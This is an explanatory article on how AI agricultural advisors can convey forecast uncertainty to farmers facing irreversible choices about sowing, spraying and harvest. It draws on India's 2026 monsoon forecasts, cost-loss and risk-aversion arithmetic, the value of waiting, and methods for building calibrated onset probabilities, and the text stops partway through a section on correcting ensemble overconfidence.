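# How AI advisors should convey uncertainty to farmers making irreversible seasonal decisions

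## Farm decisions made once a season, and the AI advisors now asked about them

An AI advisor for farmers uses a language model to answer questions by text or voice, often with forecast and crop data as inputs. Farmers ask it when to plant, spray and harvest. The right answer depends on weather that nobody can predict exactly, and a wrong one can cost much of a season's income. So it matters how an advisor estimates the chance of rain or drought, how it words that estimate, and what it recommends. Weather services have faced the same problem for much longer, and India's 2026 monsoon is a recent example of how much they can tell a farmer.

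The southwest monsoon runs from June to September and brings India nearly 75% of its rain. It normally reaches the mainland in Kerala, on the southwestern coast, around 1 June. On 15 May 2026 the India Meteorological Department, the national weather service, forecast that it would arrive by 26 May (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026, *When the rains miss 'Ashar'*), with a margin of four days either way. The department later changed the forecast to between 28 May and 3 June, according to *south west monsoon updates* on Vikaspedia, a government portal. The monsoon reached Kerala on 4 June, according to the department's *Southwest Monsoon has set in over Kerala, today the 4th June, 2026* (2026). That was nine days after the date first forecast and outside both ranges.

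The outlook for the whole season did better. On 29 May the India Meteorological Department's *Updated Long Range Forecast for the Southwest Monsoon Seasonal Rainfall* (2026) put the chance of a deficient monsoon, meaning less than 90% of average rainfall, at 60%, compared with 16% of seasons in the long record. The department's best estimate was 90% of average, plus or minus 4 points. The season ended 12.6% below average, the fourth-lowest total since 2001, according to Hindustan Times' *Southwest monsoon ends with 12.6% deficit, fourth-lowest rainfall since 2001* (2026). This was in the category the department thought most likely and within the range of its estimate.

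Much of the damage came early in the season. *El Nino impact* (Singh, 2026) reports that June rainfall was 36.5% below normal and that by the end of the month farmers had sown nearly 21% less land than a year before. Part of that gap arose because June 2025 was wetter than average. By October five states had declared drought. The area under rice was 1.556 million hectares smaller than in 2025, while the area under pulses and oilseeds had grown, according to *10 ਸਾਲਾਂ 'ਚ ਸਭ ਤੋਂ ਕਮਜ਼ੋਰ ਰਿਹਾ ਮੌਨਸੂਨ* (2026), a report in the Punjabi-language newspaper Punjabi Jagran.

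### Basic forecasting terms

Six terms recur in any discussion of such forecasts.

- A *probability forecast* gives the chance of each outcome: "a 30% chance of a dry spell in the ten days after you sow".
- A *deterministic forecast* names one outcome and gives no chance: "rain on Tuesday", on the strength of which a farmer puts off spraying.
- The *base rate* is how often an event has happened in comparable past seasons; meteorologists call it climatology. If a damaging dry spell followed the first rains in 6 of the last 20 years in a district, the base rate there is 30%.
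- *Lead time* is the time between issuing a forecast and the event it concerns. A farmer who hears on Monday that rain is coming on Thursday has three days to bring in the hay.
- *Skill* is how much better a forecast scores than a simple reference, such as the base rate. If a forecast of the first rains misses by as many days, on average, as the usual local date does, it gives a groundnut farmer no reason to change the sowing date.
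- *Calibration* is agreement between stated chances and what happens. A farmer who notes down every day with a 30% chance of rain should find that it rained on about 30% of them.

The Kerala forecast shows why a forecaster's skill should be measured against a baseline. The department's forecast missed by nine days, while predicting the usual date, 1 June, would have missed by three. But one year proves little, because arrival dates in Kerala vary around 1 June with a standard deviation of about seven days. Only a comparison over many seasons can show whether a forecaster's predictions are more accurate than the usual date.

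Base rates also depend on which past seasons count as comparable. El Niño, a periodic warming of the equatorial Pacific, tends to weaken the Indian monsoon, and in May the department expected one to develop. A minister told the Indian parliament that rainfall had been below normal in 7 of the 16 El Niño years since 1950 (IANS, *IMD forecast of El Nino helped govt prepare for weak monsoon*, 2026). That is 44%, compared with about a third of all years in the department's long record. The department used its climate models to put the chance for 2026 much higher, at 84%.

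Calibration is the hardest of the six to judge from experience, because a single outcome can neither confirm nor refute a 60% chance. The department's regional forecasts provide slightly more evidence. For each of four regions, the department divided past seasons into three equally common categories (below normal, normal and above normal) and stated the chance of each for 2026.

| Region | Chance of below-normal rain | Most likely category | Actual rainfall, % of average | Actual category |
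|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northwest India | 46% | Below normal | 94.1 | Normal |
| Central India | 43% | Below normal | 97 | Normal |
| South Peninsula | 45% | Below normal | 76 | Below normal |
| Northeast India | 33% | Normal (35%) | 74 | Below normal |

The most likely category occurred in one region of four. The forecast probabilities of those four categories add up to 1.69, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have expected only one or two hits. The northeast had its driest monsoon since 1901 after a forecast of 33%, 35% and 32%, which was almost identical to the base rate. In effect, the department had told farmers there that it did not know. An advisor that reported only the most likely category would have told them to expect a normal season.

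The national figure of 60% was therefore a poor guide for any one farm. A farmer in central India who took it as the local chance of drought and cut back on seed and fertiliser would have done so in a year when the region had normal rainfall.

### What a farmer can and cannot undo

About half of India's cultivated area depends on rainfall alone. Saha and colleagues write that for farmers there, an early or late monsoon can be "the difference between a crop and a reseeding bill". Farmers sow when sustained seasonal rain seems to have begun. If the rain stops for a week or two after the seed germinates (a false onset), the seedlings can die. Sowing again means buying more seed, paying again for labour or a tractor, and accepting a shorter growing season. Some farmers have no cash or credit left to do this, so they can sow only once.

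Waiting also carries a risk. A farmer who holds off until the rain looks settled can still decide to plant on any day, but the delays add up, and a crop planted late may still be filling its grain when the rains end. The farmer's action threshold is the probability of a dry spell above which waiting is the better choice. It depends on how much the farmer would lose by planting just before a dry spell and how much by planting late.

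Farmers choose their crop earlier and can change it until they buy seed or sow. The rise in pulses and oilseeds in 2026, as rice declined, is consistent with some farmers switching crops after a dry June, though prices and government advice also affect what people plant. On 16 June the agriculture minister asked for crop-by-crop contingency plans in districts at risk, according to *India braces for El Nino-linked dry conditions*, an AFP report in Terra Daily. The monsoon had reached Kerala twelve days earlier.

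Spraying is a smaller gamble that farmers take several times a season. Rain soon after an application can wash the product off the leaves. The farmer can spray again, but this takes more product and another day's work, and must stay within any limit the label sets on applications per season. Failing to spray can be worse, because many fungicides protect healthy leaves but do little for infected ones. A farmer who waits until the disease is visible may be too late to prevent it.

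Harvest is the hardest decision to correct because cutting a crop can't be undone. Rain on cut grain or hay causes sprouting and mould, but a ripe crop left standing may shed its grain or be flattened by a storm. Farmers deciding when to harvest need a forecast for the next few days, whereas sowing requires some idea of the next two to four weeks, and buying seed requires some idea of the whole season.

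### Forecasts for days, weeks and months ahead

India's weather service issues forecasts at all three of these ranges. Its daily forecasts come from high-resolution global and regional models. Every Thursday it updates an extended-range forecast of seven-day average rainfall and temperature for the next four weeks. It also publishes monthly outlooks and a seasonal outlook, which it issues in April and revises at the end of May.

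Weather forecasts become less reliable as lead time grows. For the next two or three days, forecasts of temperature and widespread rain are good enough for most spraying and harvest decisions. Thunderstorm rain, which supplies much of the water in the tropics, is harder to predict. A storm can soak one village and miss the next, so even tomorrow's rainfall on a particular field is a matter of chance. During the second week, forecasts of rain on a given day usually become little more accurate than the base rate. Beyond that, forecasters can say something about whether a whole week will be wetter or drier than usual, but very little about any particular day. Seasonal forecasts often shift the odds only modestly. The strongest regional signal in the 2026 outlook raised a probability from about 33% to 46%.

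AI weather models have most clearly improved forecasts up to two weeks ahead. They learn from decades of past weather instead of solving the equations of the atmosphere step by step. The best now match or beat conventional models on many standard measures, using a small fraction of the computing power. Both kinds of model are still weak at forecasting local tropical rainfall.

In May 2026 the department launched its own AI service to forecast the monsoon's advance, which Mukherjee (2026) describes in *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*. The service combines conventional models with AI and issues probability forecasts every Wednesday, up to four weeks ahead, for 3,196 blocks (subdivisions of a district) in 15 states and one Union Territory. Most of these blocks are in rain-dependent areas. Farmers receive the forecasts through the agriculture ministry's software and Agri Stack, the government's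 digital platform for farming. The Indian government had already sent AI forecasts of the monsoon's onset to 38 million farmers in 2025.

This greatly changes what farmers can ask about sowing. The department used to forecast the monsoon's arrival in Kerala and then track it across the country. It had never given a date for a particular district or block, the earth sciences secretary, M. Ravichandran, said at a press conference, according to Informist's *IMD to issue granular forecast of southwest monsoon advancement in 15 states*. The minister responsible put the new model's margin of error at around four days. The Kerala forecast also had a four-day margin, and the rains arrived five days after that window closed. A margin gives a probability only if it comes with a statement of how often the event falls inside it. If an advisor passes on "12 June, give or take four days" without one, the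 farmer has to guess whether the rains arrive within that window nearly always or two times in three.

A pilot project in Uttar Pradesh, launched at the same time, forecasts rainfall on a one-kilometre grid, close to the scale of a village. The fine grid alone does not make the forecasts reliable for a particular farm. Their value depends on how accurate they are at that scale, which has to be measured. Even a good forecast of the monsoon's onset does not predict how wet the season will be. In 2026 the rains reached Kerala only three days late, but June rainfall was still more than a third below normal.

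### The AI advisors farmers use

Farmers in India can put such questions to a person at the government's Kisan Call Centres, which have taken calls since 2004, in 22 languages. *Intent Aware Context Retrieval for Multi-Turn Agricultural Question Answering* (Vijayvargia, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which only 57% of farmers reported that the advice had solved their problem. Developers of AI advisors hope to give more useful advice, at any hour and in the farmer's own language.

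Most of these systems share a design. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five early versions deployed in Kenya and in the Indian state of Bihar. In each, one part handles the conversation by phone call, WhatsApp or app. It turns speech into text, translates it, and reads the answer aloud. The other part uses a language model, together with outside data on weather, soil and markets and relevant passages retrieved from a library of farming documents. Satisfaction was high in a study of 800 farmers, but it is a weak measure of advice about uncertain weather, because a farmer can be pleased with a confident answer and later lose the crop.

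Farmer.Chat, from the non-profit Digital Green, is among the best known of these advisors. It works through WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger in several languages, and composes its answers from retrieved documents. *AgroAskAI* (Cantonjos and Biswas, 2026) reports that its developers rely on user feedback and data from local partners to keep it accurate. Krishi Sathi, an Indian system built by Vijayvargia and colleagues, works in Hindi and English. Before answering, it asks for missing details, such as the state, season, seed variety and sowing date for a question about transplanting onions. It then looks up the closest match among some 150,000 passages from sources such as India's agricultural research council. Such passages contain standing guidance, such as when onions are usually planted, but no forecast for the coming week.

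AgroAskAI, which Cantonjos and Biswas designed for smallholders anywhere, uses separate components to fetch forecasts from OpenWeather, a commercial data service, and past weather from a NASA archive. Another component drafts recommendations, and a reviewer checks them for clarity, soundness, fairness and fit with the question. In a comparison over 20 queries, AgroAskAI included a forecast in 16 answers and ChatGPT in 7. For water conservation, AgroAskAI gave steps to carry out in 13 answers and ChatGPT in none. Cantonjos and Biswas count such steps as a strength, which they are for a task like building a rainwater tank. The comparison did not assess whether answers conveyed how certain the forecasts were.

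The preference for action is clearest in Kissan-Dost, a WhatsApp advisor in Pakistan that combines soil sensors with short-term forecasts. In *Kissan-Dost*, Ali, Khan and colleagues (2026) instruct the language model to be "concise, action-oriented". In their sample message, a cotton grower learns that soil moisture has fallen to 30% and that there is "no rain expected for the next 5 days, so you must water" by the following evening. The message cites its evidence, which many advisors don't do, but it presents the forecast as certain.

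There are good reasons for this style. Many users read little or listen to replies as voice notes, and a list of percentages is hard to follow by ear. In the Kissan-Dost trial, participants soon stopped consulting a dashboard of sensor readings but used the chatbot nearly every day. The trial had five participants at two sites, so it is weak evidence about farmers in general, but the pattern is believable. Developers' tests also encourage this style. Ali and colleagues had four language models grade the replies for correctness, coherence, relevance and conciseness. Calibration was not among the criteria, so a reply that added "there is a one in five chance of rain before Friday" would have gained nothing for it and might have lost marks for length.

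If the cotton grower irrigates and it rains after all, the loss is only some water and an evening's work. The same wording in answer to a question about sowing could lead a farmer to lose the seed. The data needed for a better answer are often already available. OpenWeather's forecast data include a probability of rain, and a long weather record, like the one AgroAskAI consults, is enough to calculate a base rate.

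## How likely bad weather must be before a farmer should act

Whether a 25% chance of a dry spell is high enough to act on depends on the farmer's action threshold. This threshold differs from farm to farm, so the same forecast can give one farmer good reason to sow and a neighbour good reason to wait.

### The cost-loss rule

Meteorologists usually analyse such choices with the cost-loss model, which *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, credits to Thompson's work in 1952. A farmer can pay a cost C to protect a crop. If the farmer doesn't pay and bad weather comes, the farmer suffers a loss L. If p is the chance of bad weather, leaving the crop unprotected costs p × L on average, while protecting it costs C whatever happens. Protection is the cheaper choice on average when p × L is greater than C, which gives the rule:

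protect when p > C / L

The ratio C / L is the farmer's action threshold. *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (Jewson, Scher and Messori, 2020) derives the threshold the same way for someone deciding whether to cancel an outdoor event.

Suppose a fungicide spray costs $30, including labour, and prevents a loss of $150 if wet weather brings disease. The threshold is 30 / 150, or 20%. At a 10% chance of disease, an unsprayed crop loses $15 on average, so the spray isn't worth $30. At 40%, it loses $60 on average, so the farmer should spray.

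L has to be the loss the spray would avoid, which can be much less than the damage the disease would do. If disease would cost $200 without the spray and $50 with it, L is $150. A late spray that saves only $75 has a threshold of 40%, even though it costs the same and the disease is just as bad.

When protection is very cheap compared with the loss, the threshold is close to zero. The National Research Council's *Uncertainty in Decision Making* (2006) reports that some American transport agencies treat their roads if there is any chance of snow or ice, because the consequences of not doing so are so severe. If protection costs more than the loss it prevents, it isn't justified even when bad weather is certain.

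The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated. If an advisor gives a 15% chance of disease when the true chance is 30%, a farmer with a 20% threshold would leave the crop unsprayed and lose $45 on average to save $30 on spraying. Even a perfectly calibrated forecast helps with this decision only if it sometimes crosses the farmer's threshold. If the chance of disease never rises above 15%, this farmer will never spray, with or without the forecast. *GenCast* therefore measures the value of its forecasts separately for many different cost-loss ratios. On its scale, a forecast scores 0 if it helps no more than the base rate and 1 if it helps as much as perfect foresight.

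### Sowing on the first rains

Sowing fits the same model, with waiting as the form of protection. The figures in this example are illustrative. A farmer can sow on the first rains or hold off until the rains have clearly settled. Compared with holding off, sowing now gains $60 if the onset is true, because the crop has a longer season. If the onset is false, sowing now loses $140 in seed, labour and a late second start. With q as the chance of a false onset:

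expected gain from sowing now = 60 × (1 − q) − 140 × q = 60 − 200 × q

The expected gain is zero when the chance of a false onset, q, is 30%, so a farmer who wants the highest average income should sow only when q is lower than that. For example, the farmer can expect to gain $10 on average when q is 25% and lose $20 when it is 40%.

The cost-loss rule gives the same threshold. The best result is to sow now and have the rains continue. Compared with that, holding off costs $60 and sowing into a false onset costs $200, so the threshold is 60 / 200, or 30%.

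Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, set up frost protection in a similar way. In one version, failing to protect a crop that freezes costs 7 units and protecting one that would have survived costs 3. A grower should then protect when the chance of a killing frost is above 3 / (3 + 7), again 30%. They also let the damage increase gradually over three degrees, since a frost can spoil part of a crop. A dry spell can also do partial damage. Suppose the 25% chance of a false onset is made up of a 15% chance of losing $140 and a 10% chance of a milder dry spell that costs only $40. The expected gain from sowing is then 45 − 21 − 4, or $20, twice as much as before. An advisor given only the total chance of a "dry spell" can't tell whether the expected gain is $10 or $20.

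The probability and the loss must therefore refer to the same event. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the onset forecasts that the Indian government sent to farmers in 2025. In these forecasts, an onset counts as true only if no ten-day period with less than 5 mm of rain in total follows within 30 days. On sandy soil, seedlings may die after a week without rain, so a farmer's chance of losing the crop there is higher than the chance of a false onset under this definition.

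### What a household can afford to lose

With a 25% chance of a false onset, sowing now gains $10 on average, but one time in four the farmer loses $140. That loss means a bad season for a household with $2,000 in savings, stored grain and animals it could sell, but it would take most of what a household with only $200 has.

Economists often allow for this with logarithmic utility, which treats equal percentage changes in wealth as equally important. Falling from $200 to $100 is then as bad as falling from $2,000 to $1,000. A household with wealth W should be indifferent between sowing and holding off when:

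(1 − q) × ln(W + 60) + q × ln(W − 140) = ln(W)

Solving for q gives the threshold:

q = ln((W + 60) / W) / ln((W + 60) / (W − 140))

| Household's wealth | Threshold for a false onset | What sowing at 25% is worth to the household |
|---|---|---|
| $150 | 11% | −$52 |
| $200 | 18% | −$20 |
| $500 | 26% | +$1 |
| $2,000 | 29% | +$8 |

The last column gives the certain gain or loss that the household would consider equivalent to the gamble. At a 25% chance of bad weather, the household with $200 should hold off, because sowing is as bad for it as a certain loss of $20. The household with $2,000 should sow, because its threshold is almost the same as the 30% calculated from average income alone.

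Aitken and colleagues likewise note that a farmer whose livelihood depends on the crop may find a 30% chance of a false onset too risky, while a neighbour with a secure job off the farm may accept it. They prove that a calibrated probability serves such a mixed group at least as well as a message that names one outcome. They also show that a forecast can make cautious farmers better off while lowering their expected income. For example, if the forecast persuades the household with $200 to hold off, it gives up $10 of expected income but avoids a one-in-four chance of being left with $60.

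Logarithmic utility is a convention, and no one has shown that it describes a particular farmer. Because it treats losing everything as infinitely bad, it implies that a household with exactly $140 should never sow early if there is any risk of a false onset, even one in a million, and few people are that cautious.

Under a safety-first rule, the household instead chooses a level of wealth it must not fall below, limits the chance of falling below it, and picks the most profitable option within that limit. Suppose a household with $200 needs $100 to last until the next harvest and will accept a 5% chance of falling short. A false onset would leave it with $60, so it should sow early only if the chance of one is 5% or less. The limit makes no difference to a household with $2,000, whose threshold stays at 30%.

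This kind of rule is easy to explain, and it may be close to how people with little to spare think. But it ignores what the household gives up. At a 6% chance of a false onset, the rule still forbids sowing, even though sowing gains $48 on average. The rule can also encourage gambling. If the same household owes a debt and needs $250 by the end of the season, holding off is certain to leave it short, while sowing early could bring it to $260. A household that cares only about reaching $250 should sow however likely a false onset is. An advisor therefore shouldn't assume that poorer households are always more cautious.

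*The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) gives an example in which a grower decides every day whether to protect against a hazard such as frost. The hazard occurs on one day in 30 on average, and protection costs a tenth of the loss. Accepting false alarms on 8% of the days without frost minimises the average monthly loss, but a rate of 23% is best for keeping the worst monthly totals low. At the forecast accuracy the paper assumes, the higher rate raises the share of frosts that are correctly forecast from about 47% to 75%. A grower who mainly wants to avoid a terrible month should therefore protect at probabilities below the cost-loss threshold.

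### Whether averages suit a decision made once a year

The usual argument for using expected value is that gains and losses even out over many decisions. A fruit grower who sprays ten times a season, at $30 a time, can rely on this to some extent, but a farmer who sows once a year has to wait much longer for gains and losses to even out.

Suppose the chance of a false onset is 25% every year, independently of other years, and a farmer always sows on the first rains. After ten years the farmer is $100 ahead on average, but has a 22% chance of being behind and a 25% chance of having exactly broken even. Ten seasons are a large part of a working life, and the farmer still has only about a 53% chance of being ahead after them.

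The household with $200 may not be able to sow early for ten seasons. If its other income only just covers its needs, a false onset in the first year leaves it with $60, and one in the second year leaves it with $120. There is a 44% chance that one of these happens. Either way, the household could not survive another loss of $140, so it can't keep sowing early long enough for the gains to make up for the losses.

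Expected value can still be a good guide for a decision made once a year. The household with $2,000 also sows only once a year, and its threshold is just one point below that of a farmer who cares only about the average. Expected value works well when the possible loss is a small fraction of what the farmer could fall back on, as with most sprays. It is a poor guide when a single loss could stop the farmer from planting the next crop.

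Losses also don't even out between neighbours. A false onset hits most farms in a district in the same week, so the relatives and moneylenders a family would turn to may be short of money too. An advisor that gives thousands of farmers the same recommendation to sow can therefore ruin many of them at once, even if its advice raises their average income over the years.

### The value of waiting a week

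Besides sowing now or holding off until the rains have settled, the farmer can often wait a week and then decide. Suppose that sowing a week later lowers the farmer's return by $8, and that by then it will be clear whether the onset was true. There is a 75% chance that it was, in which case the farmer sows and gains $52. Otherwise the farmer keeps the seed and loses nothing. Waiting is worth $39 on average (0.75 × $52), compared with $10 for sowing now.

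This changes the advice for the household with $2,000, which should sow now if it has to choose today but wait if it can decide next week. The household with $200 should wait as well, and under these assumptions it can't lose money by waiting.

Economists worked out the general argument in the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) dealt with developments that can't be undone, such as building on wild land. Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974) considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their average will make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind risk. This happens because the average leaves out what the planners could learn by waiting.

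*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) gives a formula for this. Someone who learns more before deciding can choose the best option in each case. Their expected return is the average of those best results, which is never lower than the return they could expect from choosing a single option without that knowledge. In the sowing example, a farmer who waits a week and learns whether the onset was true can expect $39. If the farmer learned nothing that week, the expected return would be at most $2, which is the original $10 less the cost of the delay. The information is therefore worth $37.

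Dixit and Pindyck made a similar argument about business investment in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. A firm that can build a factory now or later holds something like a share option, which is a right, but not an obligation, to buy shares at a fixed price. Building the factory uses up the option, so the expected profit has to cover the option's value as well as the cost of construction. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) had already shown that this value can be large and that the simple rule of investing whenever benefits exceed costs leaves it out.

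Fisher argues that the environmental and business versions are equivalent, while Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, treats them as separate concepts. They give different numbers in the sowing example. Learning is worth $37 to a farmer who is going to wait anyway, while being able to wait is worth $29 ($39 − $10) to a farmer who would otherwise sow today. An advisor comparing the farmer's real choices needs the $29 figure.

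Waiting has this value only if the farmer will learn something and can still act on it. Seed, labour and perhaps a tractor must be available next week too. *D Minus Months* makes this point about the Normandy landings of 1944. General Eisenhower postponed them by a day because of the weather, but decisions made months earlier had determined what alternatives he had. A farmer who buys a quick-maturing variety before the season is likewise paying for the chance to sow late.

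*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the argument for waiting to learn more before committing holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails for people who strongly prefer to keep their consumption steady over time. A family that needs an early harvest to get through the hungry months may be among them.

### Imperfect forecasts and a closing window

The $39 is a best case. Under the definition Aitken and colleagues use, confirming that an onset was true takes 30 days, so waiting a week can improve the odds but not settle the question. Suppose that next week's forecast correctly identifies 80% of true onsets and 80% of false ones. There is a 60% chance that the onset is true and the forecast identifies it, so the farmer sows and gains $52. There is a 5% chance that the onset is false but the forecast misses this, so the farmer sows and loses $148, the original $140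 plus the cost of the delay. Waiting is worth 0.60 × 52 − 0.05 × 148, or about $24. If the forecast is right less than about 62% of the time, the farmer does better to sow now.

The cost of delay matters as much as the quality of the forecast, and it rises as the planting window closes. The table shows what waiting a week is worth in different cases, compared with $10 for sowing now. All cases assume a 25% chance of a false onset.

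| Share of onsets next week's forecast gets right | A week costs $8 | A week costs $20 | A week costs $40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $39 | $30 | $15 |
| 80% | $24 | $16 | $3 |
| 60% | $9 | $2 | $0 |

With a forecast that is right 80% of the time, waiting a week stops being worthwhile once the delay costs about $29. So "wait and see" can be good advice in mid-June and bad advice in July, even if the chance of a false onset is the same. It is good advice only if the advisor knows roughly how much better the next forecast will be.

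Jewson and colleagues extend the cost-loss model to decisions that can wait for a better forecast, such as whether a farmer should choose a crop in February, when seed is cheaper, or in March, when the seasonal forecast is better. For a simpler example, suppose a farmer has booked a contractor to cut hay on Saturday. Cancelling costs $20 on Thursday and $60 on Friday, and rain on the cut hay would cost $200. On Friday the ordinary rule applies, and the farmer should cancel if the chance of rain is above 60 / 200, or 30%.

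On Thursday the farmer needs two other probabilities. One is the chance that Friday's forecast will be above 30%, so that the farmer ends up paying $60. The other is the chance that it rains even though Friday's forecast was below 30%. Suppose that these are 40% and 5%. Waiting then costs 0.40 × 60 + 0.60 × 0.05 × 200, or $30 on average, and the farmer should cancel on Thursday for $20. If there is only a 10% chance that Friday's forecast will be that bad, waiting costs $15 and is the better choice. In general, with C₂ as the cost of cancelling on Thursday, C₁ as the cost on Friday and r as the chance of rain after a favourable Friday forecast, the farmer should cancel on Thursday if:

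chance of cancelling on Friday > (C₂ − r × L) / (C₁ − r × L)

Here that is 10 / 50, or 20%.

When Jewson and colleagues tried this on real temperature forecasts, it led to better decisions overall than three simpler strategies, although for some combinations of costs the best of the simpler ones did better. Tropical rain is harder to predict than temperature, so the gains for a farmer deciding when to sow could be smaller. The method also requires an estimate of how much a forecast is likely to change before the next one, which weather services don't usually provide. Messori, Jewson and Scher (2022) argue in *Decide now or wait for the next forecast?* that they should, and point out that the estimate can be made from past forecasts. An advisor with access to an archive of forecasts could count how often a 25% chance of a false onset had risen above 30% a week later.

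### What an advisor has to ask

The weather service can supply the probability, but only the farmer knows most of the other figures the decision needs. Raeth and Ludwig looked for weather decisions already written out as costs and losses and found none, so they invented their own. They suggest that real figures may be too commercially or politically sensitive to publish. The FAO, the United Nations agency for food and agriculture, has a spreadsheet called FrostEcon that helps farmers weigh the costs and risks of frost protection, with a ten-hectare apple orchard as its example. It suits growers who know Excel and basic finance. An AI advisor could collect the same kind of information from many more farmers through conversation.

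Krishi Sathi already asks farmers for details such as the seed variety and sowing date. For a decision about sowing on the first rains, an advisor needs answers to four more questions:

- How much less would you expect to earn if you sowed two or three weeks later? This is the $60 in the example.
- If the seedlings died, what would it cost you to sow again, and could you get the seed? This gives most of the $140. Irrigation can reduce it, and so can insurance.
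- If this sowing failed, would your family still manage until the next harvest? The answer shows how far below 30% the threshold should be.
- What is the latest you can sow this variety, and could you still get labour or a tractor next week? This decides whether waiting is a real choice and what it would cost.

Insurance can raise the threshold considerably. If the farmer already has a policy that would pay $80 after a failed sowing, the loss falls from $140 to $60. The threshold then rises from 30% to 50% for a farmer who cares only about average income, and from 18% to 42% for the household with $200. With a 25% chance of bad weather, advice to hold off would be wrong for both.

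Rough answers from the farmer are usually enough. If the farmer puts the loss at somewhere between $100 and $180, the threshold for average income lies between 25% and 38%. A 50% chance of a false onset is above that whole range, so the exact loss doesn't matter. If the chance is 30%, which falls within the range, the advisor should ask again or say that the choice is close. In many weeks the advisor doesn't need to ask about money at all. A 60% chance of a false onset is above the threshold of every uninsured household in the example, and a 5% chance is below that of every household in the wealth table.

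The question about the family's reserves is the most delicate, because many people won't want to tell a chatbot how much money they have, and those who do may leave out a debt or a goat they could sell. An advisor can instead ask whether the family could afford to buy seed a second time. The answer is less precise than a sum of money, but it is often enough to distinguish a household that should sow at a 25% risk of bad weather from one that should not.

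## Arriving at a probability worth stating

An action threshold is useful only if the farmer has a trustworthy probability to compare with it. To produce one for the start of the rains, Aitken and colleagues start from rainfall records, add weather models, and test the result against what a farmer could have worked out alone. India's agriculture ministry used their method for the onset forecasts it sent out in 2025. The same approach would work for forecasts of frost or a wet week at harvest.

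### Defining the event

People use "the start of the monsoon" for several different events. The India Meteorological Department declares the monsoon's arrival partly from large-scale winds, while a farmer needs rain that falls on the district and keeps falling. Aitken and colleagues look for the first five-day wet spell that brings at least as much rain as a typical one in that area, and count its first day as the onset. They use a rule about dry spells in the next 30 days to exclude false onsets. They also ignore any rain before the monsoon reaches Kerala, because farmers in focus groups generally didn't think of April or May rain as monsoon rain.

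The choice of definition affected the forecasts farmers received in 2025. The ministry kept sending forecasts to an area until the department had declared that the monsoon had reached at least half of it. In five areas, one forecast went out one to three days after the monsoon had begun by the farming definition, so it gave farmers the odds of an onset that had already happened.

An advisor must also work out which event the farmer is asking about. Before the rains, a farmer wants to know the chance that the onset will come next week. Once the field is wet, the farmer wants to know the chance that this rain is a false onset (q in the sowing example), which a forecast of the onset doesn't provide. *Operational benchmarking of AI and NWP models for false monsoon onset prediction* (Gupta, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) tested seven weather models on false onsets in India's core monsoon zone. Ensembles,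 which run a model many times with slight differences, improved on the historical frequency at lead times of up to 30 days. Single forecasts were good for about ten days and then weakened.

In the 2025 programme, each probability referred to average rainfall over a square about 200 km across, so it could not show differences between neighbouring villages.

### The base rate, updated for the season so far

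Aitken and colleagues calculated past onset dates for each area from 124 years of rain-gauge records. Even a record this long has gaps, because there may be a week in July when no onset has ever fallen, although one could. They therefore place a small bell curve over each past date and average the curves:

f(x) = (1 / n) × [N(x − d₁) + N(x − d₂) + … + N(x − dₙ)]

Here d₁ to dₙ are the past onset dates, N is the bell curve, and f(x) shows how likely an onset is around date x. Summing f(x) over seven days gives the base rate for that week.

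A farmer who asks about next week already knows whether the rains have come. In one area near 18°N, the base rate for an onset in the week after 26 June is 9%. If the rains haven't started by 26 June, the chance is much higher, because only about 21% of past onsets fell later than that:

chance of onset next week, if none so far = 9% / 21% ≈ 42%

Out of 100 typical seasons, the rains would start by 26 June in 79, in the following week in 9, and later in 12. If the rains haven't started by 26 June, only the last 21 seasons still apply, and the rains start within the next week in 9 of them. The farmer is therefore still more likely than not to wait longer than a week.

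This update uses only the fact that the rains haven't come, not the reason. *India's monsoon has hit a pause* (Sangomla, 2026) reported that in mid-June 2026 the monsoon had been stalled for a week and rainfall in central India was 62% below normal. El Niño and a weak Somali Jet, the wind that carries moisture towards India, were among the causes. An updated base rate would have kept raising the chance of an onset in the following week as the normal date approached and passed, even though these conditions were holding the rain back. An advisor needs a weather model to take such conditions into account.

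### Adding weather models

*Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) compares forecasts of local monsoon onset from six AI weather models and one conventional model. In the core monsoon zone, most models' forecasts up to 15 days ahead were about two days closer to the true date than the historical average was. At 16 to 30 days ahead, most were no better than the historical average.

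For the 2025 forecasts, the team chose NeuralGCM, from Google, and AIFS, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, partly for practical reasons. GenCast performed well, but running it on decades of past seasons took about a hundred times as much computing as running the other AI models did. FuXi sometimes predicted a whole summer without an onset, and GraphCast had too little skill beyond two weeks.

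Neither model can forecast a true onset directly. To predict that an onset will come in 30 days and that no long dry spell will follow it, a model would have to forecast rainfall 60 days ahead, and no current model can do that with useful accuracy. Aitken and colleagues get round this by combining the models with the updated base rate. For each of the next four weeks, they take the updated base rate, the wettest five days that each model predicts and the driest ten days. A regression fitted to past seasons then sets the weight of each input:

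ln(chance of onset in week k / chance of onset after week 4) = constant + weighted sum of the inputs

Each week has one such equation. The chances for the four weeks and for "later" must add up to 100%, so the equations determine all five.

The weight of a predicted wet spell also depends on the base rate. If both models predict five wet days at a time of year when early rain often stops again, the blend raises the chance of onset only a little, but it raises it much more if they predict the same thing at the usual onset date. In tests on the 2000 to 2024 seasons, the blend worked better than any fixed weighted average of the same forecasts, even when the researchers picked the weights with hindsight. On the 1965 to 1978 seasons, the best fixed average did slightly better than the blend on one of three measures.

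### Correcting overconfidence

The simplest way to get a probability from an ensemble is to count the runs. If 24 of 30 runs predict the onset next week, the raw probability is 80%. Masiwal and colleagues found that such probabilities were generally too high in every ensemble they tested. Gupta and colleagues found the same for false onsets when the stated probability was high. One likely reason is that all the runs come from the same model, so they can all be wrong in the same way.

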